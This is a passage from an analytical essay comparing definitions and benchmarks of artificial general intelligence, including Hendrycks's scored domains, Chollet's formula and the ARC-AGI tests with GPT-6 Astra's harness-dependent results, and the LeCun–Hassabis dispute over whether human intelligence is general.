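They suggest capping $z_i$, for instance at 3 in either direction, so that one wildly superhuman skill doesn't swamp the rest. The "jaggedness index" for $N$ tasks is the standard deviation of the capped scores:

$$J=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_i-\bar z)^2}.$$

A machine that is equally far above or below people at everything gets an index of 0. In a worked example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 on a mathematics contest and −1.02 on a set of visual puzzles, which gives an index of 1.50. The newer Gemini 3 Pro scored 2.29 and 0.47, for an index of 0.91, so it was better on both and more even.

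Two tasks illustrate the method but are too few to describe a model. The human averages also come from different groups, because people who enter that contest are already good at mathematics. Both models would look more uneven if they were compared with ordinary adults.

### Are equal weights fair?

Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable. Moderate changes make little difference to GPT-5's score. Leaving out speed raises it from 57 to 60 percent, and doubling the weight of memory storage lowers it to 52 percent. Only drastic changes matter much, such as counting knowledge, literacy and mathematics alone, which would raise the score to 97 percent.

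The weights inside the domains may be harder to defend. Avoiding hallucinations, or made-up facts, is worth 4 points, the same as transcribing speech. Few employers would want a well-educated adult who constantly invented facts, but a machine that did so could still score 96 percent.

Changing the weights can't solve this problem, because a strength can make up for a weakness in any weighted sum. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power. If that is right, the score should depend on the lowest domain, and GPT-5 would get zero. Zero would be a poor description of a plainly useful system, but the result suggests that the average doesn't fit their own theory very well.

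A higher total leaves less room for very low scores in individual domains. A machine could total 57 percent with zeros in four domains, but it can't reach 95 percent without at least half marks in every domain.

### Giving machines tests made for people

Psychologists can draw broad conclusions from narrow tests because they know which abilities tend to occur together in people. Someone who can recall a story after a day's delay can usually also remember what their manager asked for. A machine that passes the same test may have stored the story in a way that doesn't help it remember a manager's requests. Davis's objection to giving machines professional exams applies here too.

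In *Levels of AGI*, Morris and colleagues warned that researchers should check whether psychological tests suit computers before using them. The later paper on jaggedness adds that, without evidence linking cognitive tests to practical work, users and policymakers may not know what a high or low score means.

Hendrycks and colleagues have a good answer to one version of this criticism, that companies may train their models on the test questions. Testers can reword the questions or use similar ones, and a machine that solves only the published examples doesn't pass. Hendrycks and colleagues also test narrow abilities separately, so a strength in one is less likely to hide a weakness in another. But even with both precautions, a machine might do every variant of a task without having the broader ability that the task indicates in a person.

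It is also unclear how real people would score. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100 percent represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything on the list, not just someone with a college degree. Their sample questions cover calculus, the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule and the role of Iran's Guardian Council, and many graduates would struggle with at least one. GPT-5's 57 percent therefore doesn't mean it has 57 percent of a typical graduate's abilities.

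DeepMind's newer framework would fill this gap. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, complain that existing schemes, including this one, lack robust comparisons with people and don't cover the full breadth of human cognition. They propose three steps:

1. Give the machine many private, independently checked tasks for each of ten mental faculties.
2. Give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large and representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school.
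3. Work out what percentage of these people the machine beats in each faculty.

The result is a separate score for each faculty, with no overall score. A machine below the median in any faculty has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real tasks. A machine above the median in all ten matches at least half the sample in each. Even a machine at the 99th percentile in every faculty would need further checks, because no sample captures everything people can do.

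*Levels of AGI* compared machines with people skilled at each task, but the comparison is now with adults in general. A machine could beat the median adult in all ten faculties and still do worse than the median accountant at accounting, so it might not qualify as a Competent AGI under *Levels of AGI*.

Burnell and colleagues' faculties differ from the domains that Hendrycks and colleagues use. They include attention, social cognition and metacognition (knowing about and controlling one's own thinking), but not mathematics or literacy as separate faculties. Burnell and colleagues also want testers to measure speed, but they don't count it as a faculty because it depends partly on hardware and networks. Hendrycks and colleagues have no domain for metacognition, but they do test social abilities, placing theory of mind under reasoning and the recognition of facial expressions under vision.

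The DeepMind paper profiles hypothetical machines because many of the tests don't exist yet. The largest gaps are in tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and Google's *Measuring progress toward AGI* announced a public competition to help build the missing tests. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) suggests that such gaps may also explain why machines' abilities are so uneven. On this account, some brain functions shape behavior but are hard to infer from it, so neither the training data nor the benchmarks capture them well. The paper proposes training AI on large neuroscience datasets, which nobody has yet collected.

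### Do abilities rise together in machines?

A single intelligence score makes some sense for people because their abilities tend to go together. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and he proposed a general factor, *g*, to explain it. This factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variation in test scores. Critics accept the pattern but doubt that a single ability causes it, since different tests may draw on overlapping processes.

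Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for the same pattern in language models, treating each model as a test taker and each benchmark as a test. Of the 14 benchmarks, eight had enough shared data to compare, and all 28 correlations between them were positive, with an average of 0.82. For 19 models with scores on the same five benchmarks, Krakauer then calculated the one combination of scores that captures the most variation. If $\lambda_1$ is the variation it captures and $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_5$ together make up all of it, its share is

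$$\frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_5}\approx\frac{4.50}{5}=90\%.$$

An earlier study by Ilić and Gignac, which Krakauer cites, found 66 percent across 591 models. Both figures are higher than is typical for people. But models differ from a random sample of people in three ways, each of which would make scores rise together even if the models had no general ability: newer models are better at nearly everything, models learn from much of the same text, and companies build them to do well on known benchmarks. Ilić and Gignac preferred to call what they found "general achievement", which is closer to acquired knowledge than to the ability to solve new problems.

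The pattern may also be weakening. On a set of four benchmarks, the main factor explained 92 percent of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64 percent among those released after September 2024, when models trained to reason at length began to appear. These newer models seemed to improve more on hard reasoning than on breadth of recall. The 64 percent figure comes from just four models, though, and Krakauer treats the results as provisional.

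Even a very strong general factor would not mean that models compare equally well with people on every ability. The factor is based on correlations across models, so scores in mathematics and vision could rise together with each new model while every model stayed far better than people at mathematics and far worse at vision. Krakauer observes that "general intelligence" in psychology refers to correlations between abilities, not to how many abilities there are. A family of models could therefore have a strong general factor without any of them being close to AGI as Hendrycks and colleagues define it.

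Krakauer's benchmarks also mainly cover knowledge, mathematics, science and coding, and none tests memory over several days. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, scores rose in seven of the ten domains that Hendrycks and colleagues tested, but did not change in the other three, which were memory storage, memory retrieval and speed.

### From 57 percent to 95

In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the project's website, so newer models had no official score. Todd guessed that GPT-5.4, with software that lets it work as an agent, would score higher than GPT-5, especially on memory, but would not reach 100 percent in every domain. He also doubted that 100 percent would be enough for AGI, because some abilities are hard to test.

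In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) argue that AI is about halfway to AGI and that mostly ordinary research and engineering will get it the rest of the way. Adam Khoja, who also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, put the chance of an AI scoring at least 95 at 50 percent by the end of 2028 and 80 percent by the end of 2030. In a note later added to the essay, he said that newer models had made him more confident.

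A simple projection gives a similar date. The total rose by 30 points in the 29 months between the releases of GPT-4 and GPT-5, and at that rate it would reach 95 in about September 2028. But by the same projection, the memory storage score stays at zero, which caps the total at 90. *Continual Learning*, an essay on the same results, concludes that the arrival of AGI is impossible to predict because machines lack the ability to keep learning. Whether Khoja is right depends largely on whether memory is an ordinary engineering problem.

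A machine's score also depends on what counts as memory. Developers can give a model a very long working memory, or let it save notes and search them later, which may let it correctly answer a question about yesterday's conversation. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they hide the weakness without removing it. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, though they agree that looking up a historical date on the internet doesn't show that a machine remembers it. The choice can matter a great deal, since Astra did far better on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles when it could keep its earlier reasoning.

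A longer test could help settle whether notes can substitute for long-term memory. Hendrycks and colleagues expect very long working memory to fail on jobs that take days or weeks, as the material piles up. If a machine with a notebook could work in an office for three months and learn from its mistakes as well as a new employee does, it would be hard to argue that it had amnesia.

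## Chollet's definition by efficiency of learning, and the ARC tests

In 2019 François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, proposed defining intelligence by how efficiently a system gains skills, rather than how many it has. Under this definition, a new employee's ability to learn the job counts for more than anything the employee already knows. The AI researcher Yann LeCun also stresses adaptation. Chollet designed a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, to test how efficiently a system learns, and two more versions have followed. By November 2026 AI systems had scored above 95 percent on all three, and people disagree about what those scores mean.

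### Buying skill

Chollet (2019) argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that developers can "buy" as much skill as they like at a task they know in advance, either by writing their own knowledge into the program or by giving it enough practice data. His example is a program that stores every situation it has seen along with the right response, and in a new situation copies the response to the most similar stored one. Given unlimited data from any one video game, this program could master that game, but it would be helpless in a different one.

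OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 beat top players after 45,000 years' worth of practice. When the public could play against it, people who weren't champions found ways within days to beat it reliably. The program had also learned only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100. A good human player can often play well with a new character on the first try.

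### The definition and its formula

Chollet defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account prior knowledge, experience and the difficulty of generalization.

- The scope is the set of tasks on which we compare systems. Chollet would use tasks that people can learn, because no system is good at every conceivable problem.
- Prior knowledge is whatever useful information the system has before it starts on a task, including anything its developers built in.
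- Experience is the relevant information that the system receives while learning and hasn't yet absorbed. A lesson that a slow learner needs to hear twice counts twice.
- Generalization difficulty is how far the final test differs from the practice. If the simplest rule that works in practice also works in the test, the difficulty is zero.

Generalization difficulty is the least familiar of these. Suppose a program must label points on a line, and in training it is given −0.75 as "false" and 0.15 as "true". The simplest rule that fits is to label positive numbers "true". If the test includes −0.1 and the right answer is "true", that rule fails. A program that stored both training points and copied the label of the nearer one would get it right, although it takes more space to write down.

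If we leave out an average over the different courses of training a system might have, Chollet's formula is

$$I=\underset{T}{\operatorname{Avg}}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T\,\frac{G_T}{P_T+E_T}\right].$$

For each task $T$ in the scope, $\theta_T$ is the level of skill the system has to reach and $\omega_T$ is how much we value that skill. $G_T$ is the generalization difficulty, $P_T$ is the prior knowledge and $E_T$ is the experience. Chollet measures the last three relative to the length of the shortest program that solves the task, so a $P_T$ of 0.2 means the system starts with a fifth of the information in the solution.

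Take two learners who end up playing an unfamiliar card game equally well, and set $\omega_T$ and $\theta_T$ to 1. Both start with a fifth of what they need ($P_T=0.2$). The practice games contain another three tenths, and each learner has to work out the remaining half alone ($G_T=0.5$). The first learner absorbs the practice games at once, so $E_T=0.3$ and the score is

$$\frac{0.5}{0.2+0.3}=1.$$

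The second has to go through the same games six times before any of it sinks in, so $E_T=6\times0.3=1.8$ and the score is

$$\frac{0.5}{0.2+1.8}=0.25.$$

An ordinary test of skill would give them equal scores, but by Chollet's measure the first is four times as intelligent on this task. A third player, whose developers had programmed in the complete winning strategy, would play just as well but score zero on his measure, because it had nothing left to work out.

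Nobody can apply the formula exactly, since there is no general method for finding the shortest program that solves a task. Chollet presents it as a guide for research and for designing tests, not as the one true definition. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) treats efficient learning as a clear sign of intelligence but questions whether it is all that people ordinarily mean by the word. Chollet would probably accept this doubt.

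### Two sets of grid puzzles

ARC-AGI-1 consists of 1,000 puzzles made of colored grids. The solver sees about three examples, each with an input grid and its output grid, and has to work out the rule. The solver then gets a new input and has to construct the output cell by cell, within three attempts. In one puzzle a diagonal line bounces off a red obstacle, and in another the solver has to find the shape that appears most often. Every puzzle is different, and Chollet kept 200 of them private so that developers couldn't prepare for them.

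The puzzles involve no words or pictures of real things. They assume only what developmental psychologists call core knowledge, which people seem to have from birth or soon after: basic number and geometry, the idea that objects hold together and persist, and the idea that some things pursue goals. These limits are meant to make the comparison between people and machines fair.

The first check on human performance involved only three people, all with high IQs, and at least one of them had solved each puzzle. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people later tried the private puzzles and scored 97 and 98 percent. For ARC-AGI-2, the organizers recruited more than 400 untrained members of the public and kept only puzzles that at least two of them had solved. These puzzles use the same kind of grid but combine several rules or apply them in sequence. People take about 300 seconds to solve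 each one, compared with 30 for the first set.

Progress on ARC-AGI-1 was slow for years. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that the winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20 percent of the private puzzles by trying huge numbers of combinations of handwritten operations. The best competition entry in 2024 reached 53.5 percent. Language models improved little until late 2024, when OpenAI's o1 and o3 began to reason at length before answering. Models that don't reason this way still did poorly in March 2026.

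AI systems took much less time to score well on ARC-AGI-2 than on the first version. ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025, and ARC Prize reported that the best entry in that year's competition scored 24 percent, at a cost of 20 cents per puzzle. Larger commercial systems had reached 40 to 50 percent by December, according to Mike Knoop, who co-founded ARC Prize with Chollet and was quoted in Fast Company. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists 92.5 percent for GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and 95.8 percent for GPT-6.2 in November, when several models also had 98.5 percent on the first version.

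The foundation suspects that some of this skill comes from heavy training on similar puzzles. Solutions are easy to check automatically, so a company can have a model generate puzzles like ARC's, solve them and train on the correct solutions, millions of times over. While testing Google's Gemini 3, the foundation noticed that the model referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6. ARC numbers its colors this way, but the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor the numbering. This shows that Gemini's training data included ARC material, but not how much the material helped or whether Google had trained the model for the test on purpose.

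Another worry is that a model may find the right output without having a rule it can reuse. *PotARCin* (2026) proposes checking for this by asking models to apply the rule from an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle in closely related ways.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize announced on March 25, 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The first level of each game is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The games are turn-based, so quick reflexes don't help.

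To set the human baseline, the foundation had ten members of the public try each game, in person and for the first time. It kept games that at least two of them finished. 486 people made 2,893 attempts on 414 candidate games. The baseline for each level is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it.

A machine's score depends on how many actions it needs. If the baseline for a level is $h$ actions and the machine takes $a$, it scores

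$$S=\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2,$$

with a cap so that one very fast level can't make up for failures elsewhere. A machine that needs 20 actions where people need 10 gets 25 percent for the level. Later levels count for more, and in a five-level game the last one is worth a third of the points.

The statement that humans can solve 100 percent of the games means that at least two people finished each game, not that a typical person would score 100 percent. Someone who finished every level but took 20 percent more actions than the baseline would score about 69 percent. Someone who gave up halfway through some games would score much less.

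When ARC-AGI-3 came out, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score of any leading model, 0.5 percent. In June Opus 4.8 led with 1.5 percent, according to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. In July GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 percent and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 percent. In September GPT-6 Astra came close to 100 percent.

| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 2019 | March 2025 | March 2026 |
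| Task | Infer a rule from about three examples | The same, with several rules at once | Learn a game without instructions |
| Human check | Two people scored 97% and 98% on the private puzzles | At least two people solved each puzzle | At least two of ten people finished each game |
| Early AI result | About 20% (2020) | 24% (best 2025 competition entry) | 0.5% (March 2026) |
| Best score listed in November 2026 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

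Doing well on the grid puzzles doesn't guarantee success at the games. In November a smaller model, Inkling 2 Small, scored 81.7 percent on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.6 percent on ARC-AGI-3.

### Astra's two scores

ARC Prize tested Astra with two kinds of harness, the software that passes information between a model and the game. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness and 99.9 percent with one that used OpenAI's own tools for managing memory.

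The standard harness lets a model carry forward whatever notes it chooses to write, but discards its hidden reasoning after each request. The other harness keeps the hidden reasoning and condenses the record when it gets too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and total cost for each level of "reasoning effort", a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts. These are four of the six levels, with costs rounded to the nearest $100:

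| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness that keeps reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,100) | 98.6% ($17,300) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,700) | 99.9% ($18,800) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,200) | 98.0% ($21,300) |
| None | 35.2% ($49,800) | 96.7% ($23,500) |

Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra did better with reasoning effort set to none and its earlier work preserved than with maximum effort and the standard harness. The first setup also cost less, presumably because Astra didn't have to keep working out the same things.

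Constantin's title goes too far, though, because the model also made a large difference. With the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent and Astra scored 62.7 percent. With the harness that keeps reasoning, Astra scored 99.9 percent, and OpenAI estimated that Sol would score about 30 percent. Many people compared Sol's 7.8 percent with Astra's 99.9 percent, but those scores came from different harnesses.

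The score from the standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, since they all get the same minimal help. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with only that much help. But someone deciding whether to use Astra for a job will run it with its memory tools, so the higher score describes that system better. The higher score also seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, because the human players could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. They would probably have done worse if they had forgotten everything but their notes after each move.

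Some harnesses do supply the intelligence themselves. Before the launch, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around a few of the public games. One raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game but left it at 0 on another. The foundation concluded that scores obtained with such harnesses mostly measure the ingenuity of the people who build them, and said its official scores wouldn't use any. The harness that keeps Astra's reasoning is different, because OpenAI's memory tools are for general use and contain no advice about the games. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score, but its results page gives only Astra's higher one, so the scores near 100 percent for later models may also come from runs with their companies' own tools.

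### Fewer moves than people

Astra also learned the games in fewer moves than people did. At maximum effort and with the harness that kept its reasoning, it beat the human baseline on 96 percent of levels and used 51.7 percent fewer actions per level on average. Once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected machines to still need more exploration than people even after they could finish the games.

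Astra's notes partly show how it does this. It wrote them in a compact shorthand that it invented for each game, recording where things were, what each control did and which steps to take next. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote small programs for particular games, such as a maze solver that it later extended with rules for combat and moving guards. Chollet had suggested in 2019 that a successful ARC solver might work by writing a program for each puzzle.

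However, counting actions leaves out the cost of computation. The 99.9 percent run cost about $340 per game across 55 games. Human players received about $13 per game, plus $5 if they finished it, so Astra cost nearly 20 times as much as a person who finished the game. That would disqualify it under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI, which allows a machine to cost at most five times as much as human labor. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of research on the tests, found that systems with similar accuracy can differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency.

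The count also leaves out everything Astra learned before the game began. Chollet's formula puts both prior knowledge and experience in the denominator, but ARC-AGI-3 measures only experience. Chollet wrote in 2019 that a test like ARC should not be used on systems with more prior knowledge than the test assumes, which seems to exclude every large language model. The private games are deliberately unlike the public ones, which makes it harder to prepare for them, but a model could still have practiced on thousands of other games. Astra's result is therefore strong evidence that it can learn new games of this kind quickly, but weaker evidence that it is as intelligent as a person in Chollet's sense.

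### "Not proof of AGI"

ARC Prize called Astra's result a major milestone but said it was not claiming Astra is AGI. It defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games have fixed rules and clear goals, and ARC Prize says they don't represent the complexity of the real world. Marcus agreed that the result is not proof of AGI "despite the name of the task".

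Critics see this as moving the goalposts. Before Astra came out, a contributor to the forum thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions* predicted that language models would do well on ARC-AGI-3, that Chollet would say the companies had gamed the test, and that he would then release ARC-AGI-4. The prediction was partly right. ARC Prize is planning new tests, but in its report on Astra it credits the model with real progress and doesn't accuse OpenAI of gaming the test.

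ARC Prize said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI had arrived. It uses the tests to measure the remaining gap between AI and people, and describes that gap as "definitionally a moving target". When AI closes one part of the gap, the next test has to measure another.

Chollet gave a more general reply in 2019, using chess as an example. Playing chess well is a sign of intelligence in people, because they have to learn the game, but not in a program whose programmers supplied the skill. People who stopped treating chess as a test of intelligence were therefore not being unfair to machines.

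This is convincing about chess but less so about ARC, which Chollet designed to avoid the problem. He wrote that skill at a task demonstrates intelligence only if the task is itself to learn a broad range of new skills, and he intended ARC to come close to that. He expected a machine that solved it at a human level to be able to learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations. He called these claims "highly speculative" and warned that ARC might have shortcuts. But if machines can pass three versions without being AGI, either the shortcuts exist or the tests cover too little of what people can learn. Aguilera Briones raises the second possibility, that the tests measure an aptitude for one class of puzzle.

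The next tests may make the charge harder to answer. ARC Prize is considering how to test for open-ended innovation and for AI that improves itself. The ARC tests appealed partly because ordinary people could pass them without training, so a machine's failure showed that it lacked something nearly everyone has. Few people could pass a test of scientific innovation. Such a test would still fit ARC Prize's definition, which includes any skill a human can acquire, but it would no longer compare machines with ordinary people.

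### Chollet's forecasts

In 2024 Chollet said that OpenAI had "set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years", a remark that Afifi-Sabet (2026) recalls in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*. He thought the industry had become too absorbed in large language models. Those models have since passed all of his tests. He can point out that they did so only after companies taught them to reason, and that training on more text alone never solved even the first version of the test. But the companies he criticized quickly made that change themselves.

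In February 2026 Chollet expected AI to master ARC-AGI-3 in "about one year", according to a post quoted in a Hacker News thread by intenex and others. He added that scores would rise fast if the big companies targeted the test. Astra scored 99.9 percent seven months after that post and just over five months after the test's release. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that Chollet then said progress was twice as fast as he had predicted, and moved his forecast for AGI earlier.

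How much sooner he should expect AGI depends on why he was wrong about the test. If Astra is better at learning unfamiliar things in general, he has a good reason to move his date earlier. If OpenAI trained it on many similar games, the early result mostly reflects the company's effort on that kind of game.

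## LeCun and Hassabis on whether human intelligence is general

Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficiency of learning, calls human intelligence general only in a limited sense. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks it isn't general at all. When he said so in December 2025, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, publicly contradicted him. Much of their argument is about what "general" means, but they also disagree about how to build human-level machines.

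### "Just plain incorrect"

LeCun said on a podcast that general intelligence was "complete BS", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He said that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialized and only looks general to us. One of his examples was chess, where machines easily beat people because people don't have enough memory to search through the possible moves.

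Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system has to specialize to some degree in the kind of problem it learns from. But he called brains "extremely general", because in theory a system like the brain can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He was impressed that people had invented chess, science and the 747 using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

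In February 2026 LeCun and three co-authors, Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv, answered Hassabis in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They deny confusing the two ideas and argue that people have neither kind of intelligence. People have limited memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny part of all possible problems. In their view, people feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

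### Universal intelligence

The term "universal intelligence" comes from a 2007 paper by Marcus Hutter and Shane Legg, who had earlier suggested the name AGI. They defined intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turned this into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^\pi.$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, meaning whatever chooses the actions.
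- $\mu$ is an environment, such as a game, that responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate, with the total reward in each capped at 1.
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment $\mu$.
- $K(\mu)$ is the length, in binary digits, of the shortest program that simulates $\mu$, so it measures how complex the environment is.
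- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra digit.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, the weighted sum of all these rewards, is the agent's universal intelligence.

Suppose one environment needs a program of 5 digits and another needs 20. Their weights are 1/32 and about one in a million, respectively. An agent that gets half the reward in the simple environment adds 1/64 to its score, while an agent that plays the complex one perfectly adds about a millionth. Broad competence in simple environments therefore counts for far more than excellence in one complex environment.

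Legg and Hutter's formula defines generality without mentioning people and treats it as a matter of degree, but it doesn't measure how general people are. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, for the same reason as with Chollet's formula, and the weights depend on the choice of programming language. Hassabis is right that this differs from what most people mean by AGI, because a machine could score higher than people on this measure without being able to do any particular human job.

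### No free lunch

LeCun's theoretical argument relies on the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that if every possible problem counts equally, no method does better on average than any other. David Wolpert proved this for learning shortly before he and William Macready proved it for search methods in 1997.

Suppose a program must guess the last digit of a four-digit string of zeros and ones from the first three. There are 16 possible strings, two for each three-digit opening, and any guessing rule gets exactly one of each pair right. A program that always repeats the third digit is therefore right for 8 of the 16 strings, and so is one that always guesses the opposite digit. But if only 0000 and 1111 turn up, the first program is always right and the second is always wrong.

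A learner therefore needs assumptions about the world, and no set of assumptions works for every conceivable problem. This rules out a completely general intelligence, as LeCun says in LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*. However, the theorems have little bearing on people, because most of the problems they average over have no pattern that anyone could learn. LeCun himself observes that almost everything is random by any measure of complexity. Failing to predict random digits is hardly a blind spot, and a learner whose assumptions suit the regularities of our universe could still be very general within it.

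Goldfeder and colleagues also restate the theorem in terms of energy. They argue that a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so it will lose to a specialist. This is a separate argument, and it works only if the tasks have little in common. Many skills carry over between tasks, as when learning to read helps with law, medicine and plumbing manuals. The researchers accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share a structure, but say it can also do harm when they compete for capacity.

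LeCun's examples are better evidence than the theorem. Playing chess, calculating logarithm tables and doing symbolic integration all involve patterns, and computers do them far better than we do. Some animals can echolocate. Human abilities clearly don't cover every learnable skill.

### The brain as a Turing machine

A Turing machine is an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one at a time, according to a fixed table of rules. With the right table, it can carry out any calculation that any computer can. A person with a pencil and enough paper can follow the same rules, so in this sense the brain is a Turing machine, though only an approximate one because people run out of memory and time. LeCun and his co-authors think it is far from obvious that the brain is even an approximate Turing machine, but they argue that the answer doesn't affect whether human intelligence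 is general.

They seem to be right on this point. Suppose a chess program takes a billion steps to choose a move. The former world champion Magnus Carlsen could in principle work through the same steps by hand and play the same move, but at one step per second it would take him about 32 years, so he could not do it in a match.

Hassabis's claim is also about learning, which takes more than following rules. A system that could run a program for some task might never discover that program. A home computer from the 1980s is also an approximate Turing machine, and nobody thinks it had general intelligence. Hassabis describes both brains and today's large AI models as approximate Turing machines, but a month later he said these models were "nowhere near" AGI, even though they could in principle compute anything.

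Hassabis's remark about the 747 is more persuasive. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that people have an incredible ability to adapt, but only "within the range of tasks that we evolved to address". Aircraft design and calculus are hard to fit into that range unless it is very wide. A commenter on *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* wrote that people can learn "anything not everything". The same person could become a surgeon, a pilot or a violinist, though not all three to a high standard, and many people would call that ability general.

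LeCun told Manyika that he had no doubt machines would one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains, and that "it's the word general that I just don't agree with". His disagreement with Hassabis over whether human intelligence is general is therefore mainly about how broad an intelligence must be to deserve the word.

### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

In their February paper, LeCun and his co-authors ask, "Is Magnus actually any good at chess?" They answer that Carlsen is good only by human standards, because writing a program that beats him is no longer difficult. They conclude that a field pursuing human-level performance may aim too low on some tasks and ignore others that people can't do at all.

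They sort existing definitions along two axes. The first is whether a machine can *do* tasks or can *learn* to do them. The second is the scope of the tasks: anything, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. For example, OpenAI's definition is about doing important human tasks, while Chollet's is about learning.

A good definition, in their view, must be feasible, internally consistent and assessable. They reject all the main rivals on at least one of these grounds:

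| Definition | Verdict | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues: the abilities of a well-educated adult | Inconsistent | Human cognition isn't general |
| Hassabis: pretty much any cognitive task humans can do | Inconsistent | Covers only human tasks, and only cognitive ones |
| Chollet: efficiency at learning new skills | Inconsistent | He admits that humans are general only in a limited sense |
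| Morris and colleagues: human-level performance on a wide range of tasks | Not feasible | Too many tasks to perform with finite resources |
| Legg and Hutter: achieving goals in a wide range of environments | Not feasible | No finite system does well in every computable environment |
| OpenAI: outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | Inconsistent and not assessable | Leaves out unpaid tasks, and the list of tasks keeps growing |

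The charge of inconsistency is mostly a complaint about the name. Hendrycks and colleagues already call a machine that meets their definition "human-level AI", which avoids the contradiction. LeCun and his co-authors reply that words matter when they define a field's goal, and that the belief that humans are general has led researchers to try to imitate them. The worry about imitation is fair, but a machine can match human performance without working as people do.

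The objections about feasibility are weaker. Legg and Hutter's formula gives every agent a score and doesn't require any agent to do well everywhere. Morris and colleagues' definition concerns human tasks, all of which are already performed by one finite human brain or another, so finite resources must be enough, even if doing them all would be hard for one machine.

The paper proposes replacing the concept of AGI with superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI). An SAI could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans can't. It is measured by how quickly it learns new skills.

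### Does SAI pass the same tests?

SAI is probably feasible if we don't take its definition too literally. A machine that learns each task when needed doesn't have to be good at everything at once. But it can't *exceed* people at noughts and crosses, since a careful person already plays perfectly. The definition in the abstract excludes such trivial cases by requiring the machine to exceed humans only at anything *important* that they can do, but it then depends on what "important" means.

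Dropping the word "general" lets the authors avoid the contradiction they find in other definitions. But they still compare the machine with people, even though they warn against tying benchmarks to human performance. SAI is also about as broad as most versions of AGI. The paper's slogan is that the AI that folds our proteins shouldn't be the AI that folds our laundry, yet an SAI must be able to learn both tasks. These claims could both hold if a single learning method produced many separate specialists. The paper also counts a large model as specialized if it sends different tasks to different internal parts. By that standard, even a machine that did everything well could count as support for specialization, and it is hard to see what would count against it.

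SAI does worst on the third criterion. Speed of learning can be measured for one task, but scoring the whole machine requires a list of tasks and a weight for each. Suppose machine A learns to predict protein shapes in 1 day and to fold laundry in 100, while machine B takes 10 days for each. If the two tasks count equally, A averages 50.5 days and B averages 10, so B learns faster. But if protein prediction counts for 95 percent, A's average falls to about 6 days and A learns faster.

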